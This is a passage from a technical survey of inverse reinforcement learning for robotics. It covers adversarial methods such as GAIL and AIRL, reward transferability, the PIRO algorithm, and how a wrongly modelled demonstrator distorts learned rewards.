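When the policy turns right less often than the demonstrator, right turns earn more reward than left turns. If it overshoots and turns right 95% of the time, left turns earn more. The reward corrects the current policy's differences from the demonstrator, so once the two match, $D$ is one half and the reward is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ everywhere. A new policy trained on this finished discriminator would not learn to prefer right turns. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that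 GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward function.

The one exception is tasks in which attempts can end early, where a constant positive reward favours longer attempts. Gleave and Toyer cite an experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose attempt ends when it falls. A fixed reward for every step before the end was enough to produce competent-looking behaviour. Since $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative, GAIL has this advantage on such tasks whatever its discriminator has learned.

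An output near one half doesn't prove that the policy has matched the demonstrator, either. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a tabletop game played with a peg and a ball, trained GAIL until the discriminator's loss was about 0.68 and its accuracy 55–60%. Pure guessing gives a loss of 0.69 and an accuracy of 50%, so the imitation should have been close, but the policy played badly. The discriminator's score fell steadily as the peg got farther from the ball, so it had learned something relevant, but the differences in score were small and the policy didn't exploit them. The training procedure also froze the discriminator at times, depending on its accuracy, which could keep its accuracy near chance even against a poor policy. *KlaskTron-IL* suggests using such a discriminator to find useful terms for a hand-written reward, which seems reasonable even though the discriminator failed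 as a reward itself.

### Putting the policy into the discriminator

The proof that guided cost learning is equivalent to training a GAN relied on a discriminator with a special form:

$$D(\tau) = \frac{e^{f(\tau)}}{e^{f(\tau)} + \pi(\tau)}.$$

The program computes $\pi(\tau)$ from the policy, so the network has to learn only $f$. This discriminator's output also ends at one half, but that now requires $e^{f}$ to equal the policy's probability, so $f$ can't become constant unless the policy is uniform. Fu and colleagues were apparently the first to implement the idea, and found that it failed on all but the simplest of their four benchmark tasks. A discriminator that classifies whole trajectories overfits easily and gives the policy a poor learning signal.

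Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), judges one step at a time:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The policy's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$. Since $1 - D = \pi / (e^f + \pi)$, the denominators cancel:

$$\log D - \log(1-D) = \log \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{\pi(a \mid s)} = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

For example, if $e^f = 0.8$ and the policy takes the action with probability 0.2, then $D = 0.8/(0.8+0.2) = 0.8$. The reward is $\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.2 = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Adding $f = \ln 0.8 \approx -0.22$ to the action's negative log-probability, $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$, gives the same reward.

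The term $-\log \pi$, summed over each attempt and averaged over attempts, is the entropy bonus of entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. The policy is therefore trained on the objective that MaxEnt IRL assumes the demonstrator followed, with $f$ as the reward. The discriminator's update also resembles the MaxEnt gradient. Each demonstrated pair pushes $f$ up in proportion to $1-D$, and each pair from the policy pushes it down in proportion to $D$. In the example, where $D$ is 0.8, a demonstration would raise $f$ with a weight of 0.2 and an attempt by the policy would lower it with a weight of 0.8. Fu and colleagues show that this update matches an importance-sampled MaxEnt gradient when the policy is optimal for the current $f$. In practice the policy is never quite optimal, because the program improves it only a little between updates.

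If training converges, $D$ is one half everywhere and the policy equals the demonstrator's, $\pi_E$. Then

$$f(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

The second equality is one of the soft Bellman equations. The advantage, $Q - V$, measures how far an action's value is above or below the state's overall value. At the junction, $f$ would be −0.22 for turning right and −1.61 for turning left.

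This reward is valid but disappointing, because it is the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy and so makes a robot copy the demonstrator even after the dynamics have changed.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

To get something more portable, Fu and colleagues split $f$ into two networks:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping, so $h$ can account for any shaping in the advantage and leave $g$ as the reward. With deterministic dynamics and a true reward $r(s)$ that depends only on the state, the advantage is $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which matches the split exactly if $g$ is the reward and $h$ is the value function.

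$g$ can fit the true reward, but it doesn't have to. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant if training reaches the optimal $f$, the true reward depends only on the state, and the dynamics are deterministic and decomposable. Dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if both are linked to a third state.

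The proof starts from the fact that two state-only rewards that explain the same behaviour differ by $\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for some potential $\Phi$. Since both rewards depend only on $s$, their difference can't depend on $s'$, so all the states reachable in one step from $s$ must have the same potential. The links between states extend this equality to every state, so the potential is constant, and so is the difference between the rewards.

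The room with two doors, from the discussion of potential shaping, shows what each condition contributes. The true reward is 1 in $s_2$ and 0 elsewhere. All three wrong rewards in the earlier table gave different amounts to "left" and "right" in the starting state, which a state-only $g$ can't do. The demonstrations do determine that $g(s_2)$ exceeds $g(s_1)$ by 1, so a robot trained on $g$ makes the right choice when the doors are swapped. But the room isn't decomposable, because no state leads to both $s_1$ and the exit. Subtracting 3 from both $g(s_1)$ and $g(s_2)$ wouldn't affect the fit, since every attempt passes through exactly one of them. In the rebuilt room, where "left" goes straight to the exit, the robot would then go left to avoid a reward of −2 in $s_2$. Letting the robot wait in any state would link all the states and remove this freedom, because whether the demonstrator lingered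 in a state would give information about its reward.

The leftover constant is harmless only if all attempts last the same number of steps. Otherwise, adding a constant to every step makes the robot finish sooner or take longer. Gleave and Toyer point out that AIRL's training data stop when an attempt ends, so it can't learn the value of having finished. They recommend comparing such algorithms on tasks of fixed length.

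### Mazes and ants

Fu and colleagues first tried AIRL on randomly generated problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state. When $g$ depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and the policy for that reward stayed optimal when they replaced the transition probabilities. When $g$ also depended on the action, AIRL learned a shaped advantage function, and the resulting policy did only slightly better than random with the new probabilities.

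AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well at imitation when they had 50 demonstrations per task and the environment did not change. The trajectory version uses the discriminator $D(\tau)$.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory version | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
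| AIRL, state-only | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Demonstrator | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

The state-only restriction did not lower scores much except on the half-cheetah, where it halved the score. This may be because the standard reward for this task includes a penalty for motor effort, which depends on the action.

The more important experiments changed the environment after the reward had been learned. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. A wall forced it to go round on the left during training and on the right during the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The action-dependent rewards encouraged the old path, which was now blocked.

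In the second, the demonstrator was a four-legged simulated "ant" running forwards, and the test ant had its two front legs shrunk and disabled. A new policy trained on the state-only AIRL reward scored 130.3. Under this policy, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, a gait that appeared in none of the demonstrations. The policy GAIL learned on the healthy ant scored −58.8 on the disabled one. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5.

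The comparison with GAIL is a little unfair, since the AIRL policy was trained with the disabled legs and the GAIL policy wasn't. A better comparison is with the new policies that Fu and colleagues trained on the trajectory version's rewards. Those policies scored about −44, but the rewards had failed even on the healthy ant. The design also gave AIRL some help, because $g$ was a linear function of the state in these experiments and a reward for running forwards is close to linear in forward speed. AIRL still reached only 41% of the score achieved with the true reward.

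As with the PR2's pouring cost, the finished reward can work poorly for training a new policy. The discriminator learns to separate the demonstrations from the current policy's attempts and can lose its ability to separate them from those of earlier, worse policies. Fu and colleagues reduced this problem by including attempts from the previous 20 rounds in the discriminator's training data.

### Attempts to reproduce it

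Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, reimplemented AIRL with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, and couldn't get it to work. After a great deal of tuning, its policies earned 19% of the demonstrator's return on the half-cheetah and at most 1% on the hopper, walker and ant, with 1 to 16 demonstrations. A sample-based version of MaxEnt IRL earned 54% to 98% on the same tasks. Policies trained from scratch on MaxEnt IRL's finished rewards earned 79% to 96% of the demonstrator's return. A policy trained the same way on AIRL's reward, which they tested only on the half-cheetah, earned −3%.

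MaxEnt IRL with a state-only reward also scored 145.5 on the disabled ant, and Ni and colleagues' own method, which matches the distribution of states the demonstrator visits, scored 141.1. Both are slightly above AIRL's original 130.3. Restricting the reward to the state seems to have made it transferable, and the discriminator seems to have contributed little.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, blame the failures on using soft actor-critic to learn the reward. They instead learned the reward with PPO, which, like Fu and colleagues' algorithm, uses only fresh attempts by the current policy. They then used soft actor-critic to train the new policy on the finished reward. The new policy did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward, on the original maze and ant transfers and on three harder variants. Learning the reward with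 soft actor-critic transferred badly, although it imitated better in the original environment.

So the original transfer result holds up with the right algorithm, but it is less clear why the algorithm matters. Zhang and colleagues derive an extra term that soft actor-critic's entropy bonus leaves in the reward, but their derivation assumes that the demonstrator had no such bonus, contrary to the MaxEnt model that AIRL is built on. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same people, attributes the failure to noisier updates instead.

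Zhang and colleagues treated the reward as learned after 4 million steps in the maze and 9 million with the ant. At the PR2's 20 steps per second, 9 million steps would take 125 hours of continuous motion.

### Random outcomes and rewards for actions

Fu and colleagues state their main transfer theorem for any decomposable dynamics, but their proof works only for deterministic ones. If an action can lead to several next states, the shaping term depends on the average potential of those states, and two actions can have the same average even if their next states have different potentials. Gleave and Toyer therefore list deterministic dynamics as an assumption of all the AIRL theorems.

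*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which this can go badly wrong. There are two states, and whatever the robot does, it ends up in the first with probability 75% and in the second with probability 25%. The true reward is 1 in the second state. Since actions make no difference, the demonstrator picks them at random, and would do the same if the reward were −1. Either state can lead to both, so the dynamics are decomposable, and both rewards are state-only. A robot that learned the reward with the wrong sign would avoid the second state once its actions could affect where it ended up.

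Zhang and colleagues had proposed replacing decomposability with the condition that $P - I$ has rank one less than the number of states, where $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy. The two-state example also satisfies this condition. But $P$ averages over the actions, and the information about the reward lies in the differences between them. The follow-up paper proves that very large random matrices nearly always satisfy the rank condition, but this is of little use if the condition doesn't guarantee recovery.

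Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour built their example to show that two environments can pass the rank test and still be too alike for a finite number of demonstrations to reveal the reward's sign. They propose measuring how different two environments are by the angles between their sets of possible shaping terms, instead of using a yes-or-no test. They also give a more modest guarantee that a reward learned in a single environment transfers to sufficiently similar dynamics.

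Random transitions also make AIRL's training signal noisier. The split form of $f$ depends on the actual next state, so a lucky outcome makes an action look better than it was. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) addresses this by including a learned transition model in the shaping.

The theory doesn't cover rewards that depend on the action. If $g$ may depend on the action, then under deterministic dynamics any choice of $h$ fits, because $g$ can make up the difference, and the split between them no longer means anything. If $g$ can't depend on the action, it can't represent a demonstrator who saves motor effort. There is no easy compromise, because Fu and colleagues prove that when the true reward is state-only, only a state-only learned reward is safe under all dynamics. People still use the action-dependent form. *Integrating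 AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026), for instance, defines $g$ on both the state and the action. This may be fine for control in the environment of the demonstrations, but AIRL's guarantee doesn't cover using the reward in other environments.

### Why the training is unstable

In the junction example, the reward for turning right fell below the reward for turning left as soon as the policy overshot. Each network's target changes whenever the other network learns, so training can go on for a long time without settling. The theory describes the point where both networks stop changing, but doesn't show that training reaches it. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) adds that AIRL doesn't quite fit the standard GAN analysis, because its discriminator contains the policy and therefore changes whenever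 the policy does. The paper calls the method's justification "currently not well understood".

The reward formula also matters. GAIL's $-\log(1-D)$ is 2.3 when $D$ is 0.9 and 6.9 when $D$ is 0.999, so a few pairs with $D$ very close to 1 can dominate an update. Clipping the largest rewards helps prevent this. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) compares several formulas and notes that AIRL's is symmetric, penalising a pair the policy produces too often as strongly as it rewards one produced too rarely.

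Researchers agree less about whether to train the discriminator or the policy more. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies the adversarial approach to language models, gives the discriminator several updates for each policy update, because an undertrained discriminator produces a noisy reward that the policy can exploit. Zhang and colleagues instead give the policy several updates for each discriminator update, because their discriminator tends to overfit. Both could be right for their own tasks, so a robotics team has to find the balance by trial and error.

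### Trust region reward optimisation

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, drop the discriminator and try to make every change to the reward an improvement. Improvement here means a higher $\ell(\theta)$, the average log probability of the demonstrator's actions under the optimal policy $\pi_\theta$ for the reward $r_\theta$. Up to a constant, it can be written as

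$$\ell(\theta) = J(\pi_E, r_\theta) - J(\pi_\theta, r_\theta),$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected return plus its entropy bonus. The difficulty is in the second term, because $\pi_\theta$ changes with the reward, and finding it means solving a reinforcement learning problem for every candidate. Chen and colleagues replace it with the optimal policy for the current reward, $\pi_{\text{old}}$:

$$\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta) = J(\pi_E, r_\theta) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}, r_\theta).$$

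At the current parameters, this surrogate has the same value and the same slope as $\ell$. Further away it is too optimistic, since $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is no longer the best policy for the new reward and the demonstrator looks better by comparison. Chen and colleagues bound the error. If $\epsilon$ is the largest change in the reward of any state and action, then

$$\ell(\theta_{\text{new}}) \;\geq\; \ell_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{new}}) - C\epsilon,$$

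where $C$ depends on the number of actions, the size of the rewards and the discount factor. The algorithm chooses the new reward to maximise the right-hand side. Keeping the old reward would make the right-hand side equal to $\ell(\theta_{\text{old}})$, so the maximum is at least that large, and $\ell$ can't fall. It then finds the optimal policy for the new reward and repeats. The same reasoning underlies trust region policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that limits how far a policy can move in each update.

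The guarantee assumes a finite set of actions, bounded rewards and an exactly optimal policy at every step. Changing the rewards by at most $\epsilon$ can raise the surrogate by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, while the first of the terms that make up $C$ is $2|\mathcal{A}|/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. For four actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, the gain is at most $200\epsilon$ and the penalty at least $80{,}000\epsilon$. The right-hand side is therefore always largest when the reward doesn't change, so the algorithm, if followed exactly, satisfies the guarantee only by leaving the reward as it is.

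Chen and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ is often too large, so their practical algorithm, proximal inverse reward optimisation (PIRO), replaces it with an adjustable coefficient. PIRO measures how much the reward has changed on a sample of demonstrated and attempted state-action pairs. It raises the coefficient for the next update if the change is well above a target, and lowers it if the change is well below. Between reward updates, PIRO improves the policy with several rounds of soft actor-critic. The guarantee doesn't cover this version, so the support for PIRO is experimental.

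The tests used nine simulated tasks with one demonstration each, except the task of a hand with a pen, which had ten. ML-IRL, the closest earlier method, takes a plain gradient step on the reward after each policy update and shrinks the steps on a fixed schedule.

| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | AIRL | f-IRL | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5926.2 | 996.9 | 991.4 | 980.4 | 5382.5 | 5967.2 |
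| Humanoid | 5501.0 | 508.4 | 281.4 | 470.4 | 5573.4 | 5954.9 |
| Walker | 5524.5 | 4158.1 | 72.8 | 243.8 | 4794.7 | 5643.7 |
| Hopper | 3632.8 | 3535.7 | 13.5 | 361.7 | 3316.4 | 3362.0 |
| Half-cheetah | 12266.1 | 1298.8 | 2251.4 | −0.7 | 11873.2 | 12587.4 |
| Ant in U-shaped maze | 35.6 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 25.7 |
| Ant in medium maze | 26.9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| Ant in large maze | 11.5 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 8.8 |
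| Hand with pen | 1062.5 | −8.7 | −593.9 | −65.3 | −251.2 | 254.0 |

PIRO had the best score of these methods on every task except the hopper, and its learning curves were generally steadier. But its lead over the adversarial methods is probably exaggerated. Ni and colleagues reported that f-IRL reached 63% to 95% of the demonstrator's return on the ant, walker, hopper and half-cheetah from a single demonstration. In Chen and colleagues' runs, which used the same demonstrations but standardised batch sizes and training lengths, it reached only 0% to 17%. If the standardisation hurt f-IRL that much, it may have hurt GAIL and AIRL too. ML-IRL is a safer comparison because it clearly worked in these runs. PIRO improved on it by a modest 1% to 18% on the five running tasks, and by large margins in the mazes and with the pen. PIRO is also slow, taking 96 to 178 seconds per iteration compared with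 5 to 8 for AIRL.

All of these scores come from policies trained alongside the reward. To test whether a reward could be reused, Chen and colleagues learned one in a simulated lunar lander, then added random wind and trained a new policy on it. The lander usually came down safely but sometimes failed. This is encouraging, but adding wind is a much milder change than losing two legs.

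## When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

IRL infers a reward from behaviour by assuming some relationship between the two. Several rewards can fit the behaviour even when this assumption is correct. When it is wrong, the best-fitting reward may not be the demonstrator's, and more demonstrations will make the estimate more precise but not more accurate.

### What MaxEnt IRL assumes about people

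| Assumption | How a robot demonstration can break it | Likely error in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator has one fixed reward | Two operators record the data, and one values speed while the other values gentle contact | A compromise that suits neither operator |
| Errors are random, have a known noise level, and become rarer as the stakes rise | A delay in the remote control makes the operator overshoot the same way every time | The overshoot looks intentional |
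| The demonstrator knows the dynamics | The operator thinks a dry patch of floor is slippery and steers round it | A penalty for that patch |
| The demonstrator observes what the robot observes | A person guiding the arm feels the plate touch the rack, but the cameras don't show the contact | Deliberate corrections look random |
| The reward belongs to the class that the program searches | The operator avoids scratching the counter, but no feature measures scratches | The penalty falls on a related feature, such as the arm's height |

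The mismatch in the fourth row can make the learned reward miss what matters most. Suppose the rim of the plate catches on the rack in half of the demonstrations. The person feels this and shifts the plate sideways, but otherwise lowers it straight down. The two situations look identical in the recordings, so the person seems to shift the plate half the time for no reason. MaxEnt IRL then assigns the same reward whether or not the person shifts the plate, even though shifting saved the plate when the rim caught.

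Real data sets often break several assumptions at once. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that robot demonstrations often come from operators of differing proficiency. People also depart from the model in ways that psychologists have documented. For example, Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people are often sensitive to risk and seem to discount hyperbolically, more steeply over the near future than over the far future. Most IRL assumes indifference to risk and a constant discount factor.

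### Equal stakes that look unequal

A wrong noise level can distort the reward even if the demonstrator's errors really are random. When two options differ in total reward by $\Delta$, the model predicts that the demonstrator picks the better one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \Delta}},$$

where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. A higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes.

Suppose an operator demonstrates two tasks, putting a mug on a shelf and racking a plate. In both, the careful way earns 1 more unit of reward than the careless way. The mug is easy to handle, so $\beta$ is 2 and the operator manages the careful way 88% of the time. The plate is awkward, so $\beta$ is 0.5 and the figure is 62%. An analyst who assumes that $\beta$ is 1 in both tasks estimates each reward gap from the log odds, which are $\ln(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$ for the mug and $\ln(0.62/0.38) \approx 0.5$ for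 the plate. The estimated gap is therefore four times as large for the mug as for the plate, although the true gaps are equal.

A robot that has time to do only one of the tasks carefully will choose the mug. It would do so even if the plate really mattered three times as much, because the inferred gap for the plate would then be only 1.5. More demonstrations don't help, because each percentage depends only on the product $\beta\Delta$.

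### Learning the errors along with the reward

The analyst could try to learn both the reward and how the demonstrator errs from the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this can't work without further assumptions (*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, 2017). They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. The learner gets the best possible data, which is complete knowledge of the policy $\pi$ and the environment, and has to find a pair $(p, R)$ for which $p(R) = \pi$.

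Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner ignores its input and always returns $\pi$, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. Observing the person in more environments can resolve the ambiguity left by a correct model, but it needn't help here. The robot could perform very badly as a result. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the robot follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible regret.

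When a problem has too many solutions, the usual response is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Running any valid pair produces $\pi$, so no pair can be much simpler than $\pi$. But some absurd pairs are almost that simple, since they consist of $\pi$ and a few extra lines of code. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that always returns $\pi$. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever action $\pi$ takes and 0 for the rest, with a planner that maximises immediate reward. A third reverses the sign of that reward and has the planner minimise it.

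The same reversal can be applied to a sensible reward and planner. A person who racks plates well may want them racked and plan competently, or may want them on the floor and plan so badly that they always achieve the opposite. These explanations are about equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't settle whether the person's reward is the sensible one or its negative.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, informally, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible planner has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. For instance, it has to account for why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person from day to day. The claim is plausible but hard to test without a definition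 of "sensible", and the problem of the reversed reward would remain even if it were false.

One reply is that a team can use evidence besides behaviour in the task. If a lab asks an operator to rack plates and the operator agrees, that is evidence of the operator's goal. Psychologists have also measured many common errors, and a team can measure its own operators' errors. Armstrong and Mindermann are sympathetic to this reply. They argue that people often agree when they judge each other's preferences, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation. A few of these assumptions might be enough to infer the rest from data.

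Information about how a person decides could help too. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet in poker. She may want the money and expect to win because her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and expect to lose because he is playing so confidently. Her call fits both explanations, but someone who could see whether she based it on her cards or on his behaviour would know which was right.

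The reply doesn't refute the theorem, because agreeing to rack plates is also behaviour, and a strange enough planner could produce it under a different reward. Treating the agreement as evidence requires assuming that people mostly mean what they say. This assumption is far weaker than those of MaxEnt IRL, and hardly anyone would dispute it for an operator in a robotics lab. It is enough to rule out both the zero reward and the reversed one.

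Trade-offs are harder to infer. An operator who slows down near the rack may be protecting the plates or may be judging depth poorly through a camera. Repeating the task with unbreakable plates would help distinguish these explanations, but only if the operator knows the plates can't break and doesn't slow down out of habit. The theorem is therefore a small worry for inferring what a demonstrator is trying to do, but a larger one for inferring how much they would give up to do it.

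Learning the errors from data has also proved difficult. Skalse and Abate cite an attempt by Shah and colleagues to learn the behavioural model and the reward in two separate steps, which ran into significant practical problems. Some error in the model will remain, so it matters how much of it a learned reward can tolerate.

### Which errors are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked this out for the standard models, assuming unlimited data. Their stricter standard requires the learned reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. By this standard, the maximum causal entropy model tolerates only one kind of error, a wrong noise level that is the same throughout the task. It does not tolerate noise that varies between the tasks. If $\beta$ had been 2 for both the mug and the plate, the analyst would have inferred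 a gap of 2 for each, and the trade-off between them would have been right.

Their weaker standard requires only that the inferred reward and the true reward have the same best policies. A model that assumes a strictly optimal demonstrator fails even this standard if it is wrong in any way. The Boltzmann-rational model does much better. It makes the probability of an action proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*}$, where $Q^*$ is the action's value if the person behaves optimally afterwards. It leads to the correct best policies for any demonstrator who takes the best actions most often and every other action occasionally.

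MaxEnt IRL lacks this tolerance because it gives extra value to actions that keep many options open. Suppose a person can pick up a mug by its handle in one way, or by its rim in four equally good ways. The person is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$ and values the rim 0.2 more, so they reach for it 55% of the time. In MaxEnt IRL's model, the four grasps add $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ to the value of reaching for the rim. To fit the 55% rate, the learned reward must therefore be $1.39 - 0.20 = 1.19$ higher for the handle than for the rim. A robot trained on this reward always uses the handle, even though the person prefers the rim.

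An error in the dynamics or the discount factor removes the guarantee for nearly every natural model, by both standards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a slightly wrong value isn't guaranteed to give a similar reward, as Skalse and Abate had expected it would in 2022. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. However small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics, the distance between the learned reward and the true one can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

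Their explanation for the discount factor uses potential shaping. A robot can go from $s_0$ to $s_2$ directly or through $s_1$. The analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.99, and the learned reward happens to include a potential of 200 at $s_1$. This adds 198 for entering $s_1$ and subtracts 200 for leaving it one step later. Discounting reduces the later loss to $0.99 \times 200 = 198$, so the two cancel. If the correct discount factor is 0.98, the loss counts for 196 and the route through $s_1$ gains 2, which is enough to reverse the choice in a task worth 1.

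A demonstrator's false belief about the dynamics can cause a similar reversal. Suppose the demonstrator believes that a robot told to move right will go straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal chances. One reward gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 under the demonstrator's belief, so they predict the same demonstrations. If the robot in fact always goes straight, moving right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

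Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful. A demonstrator who prefers one option by 0.1 chooses it 52.5% of the time, and one with the opposite preference chooses it 47.5% of the time, so a bias of five percentage points is enough to make one look like the other.

These are worst-case results, and a single pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee. The pairs in the examples are odd. Few people have a reward that favours diagonal moves and penalises straight ones, and a penalty on large rewards would discourage a potential of 200 in a task worth 1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards could avoid some failures, if the true reward satisfies the restriction. Their distance also ignores how much is at stake, so it treats a reversed preference of 0.1 as a complete failure even if the mistake would reduce the reward by only 0.1.

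The results therefore show that a roughly correct model doesn't guarantee a roughly correct reward, but they don't show how often it produces one. In more encouraging experiments, Chan and colleagues, whom Skalse and Abate cite, found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the reward, but the errors shrink as the models improve.

### When every demonstrator is flawed

Kim and colleagues replace the noise model with a bound on how badly each person performs. For each demonstrator $k$, the team declares a number $\epsilon_k$, the most by which that person's return could fall short of the best possible. Let $d_k(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that the person spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The method keeps every reward $r$ that satisfies

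$$\max_d \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, d(s,a) \;-\; \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, d_k(s,a) \;\leq\; \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

where $d$ ranges over what any policy could achieve. The rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes their scale. The survivors form the feasible reward set, and a linear programme can search it.

Adding another demonstrator can only shrink this set, and the true reward stays in it as long as the declared bounds are correct. If the demonstrators are competent at different parts of the task, the set can also narrow to rewards that favour the best behaviour, even when no single demonstrator comes close to that behaviour.

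Kim and colleagues prove that MaxEnt IRL can fail where their bound is tight. Their counterexample has one state and two actions, of which $a_1$ is better. A good demonstrator takes $a_1$, say, 95% of the time, with a declared bound of 0.05. Several bad demonstrators always take $a_2$, with a declared bound of 1. MaxEnt IRL fits one reward to everybody's choices, so with enough bad demonstrators it will assign $a_2$ the higher reward. Giving the bad demonstrators a lower inverse temperature only raises the number needed. With $\beta = 4$ for the good demonstrator and 0.5 for the bad ones, eight bad demonstrators are enough.

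In the feasible-set method, the bad demonstrators' bound of 1 excludes no rewards, so they don't affect the set. The good demonstrator's bound excludes every reward that favours $a_2$ by more than about 0.053. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MaxEnt IRL, because an analyst who knew that some demonstrators might be useless could ignore them by setting their $\beta$ to zero.

The feasible set still contains many rewards, including a constant one, and the method picks the reward under which the average demonstrator beats a baseline policy by the most. In the counterexample, a baseline that always takes $a_2$ leads to the right answer. Kim and colleagues suggest a random policy when there is no natural baseline, but here random choices are better than the average demonstrator. With a random baseline, the method would select the reward that favours $a_2$ by 0.053, and a robot trained on it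 would always take $a_2$. The baseline has to be worse than the demonstrators, as Kim and colleagues assume, and a team has to check that it is.

They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, some of which are shortcuts. The score measures how far the truly optimal behaviour falls short under the learned reward, so lower is better.

| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 demonstrator | Feasible set, 20 | MaxEnt IRL, 1 demonstrator | MaxEnt IRL, 20 |
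|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The result in the second row is more impressive, because none of the 20 demonstrators knew more than one portal. MaxEnt IRL barely improved, since 19 of the 20 demonstrators did the wrong thing for every portal. The other experiment used a language model, so the method has not yet been shown to work on a robot.

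The main practical difficulty is choosing $\epsilon_k$. A bound that is too small can exclude the true reward, and one that is too large rules out few rewards. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data, but this requires some other way to measure performance.

### Adding comparisons and failures

People can also judge behaviour that they can't perform well. In the example of the mug and the plate, the analyst could show the operator two recordings, one with the mug handled carefully and the plate carelessly, and the other with the reverse. The operator would pick each about half the time, whatever their noise level, because the stakes are equal and the difficulty of handling the plate no longer affects the answer. The analyst would then correctly infer equal stakes.

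Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, combine such comparisons with successful and failed demonstrations. Their method, LEOPARD, turns all of them into rankings. A successful demonstration ranks above the robot's own attempts and a failed one below them, and a person can also rank the demonstrations within each group. For each trajectory $\tau$ in a ranking, the program computes the probability of choosing it over everything ranked below it,

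$$\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau)} + \sum_{\tau' \text{ below } \tau} e^{\beta R(\tau')}},$$

and trains the reward network to raise the product of these probabilities. If the loss falls below $\ln 2$, every one of the probabilities is above one half, so the learned reward agrees with every ranking.

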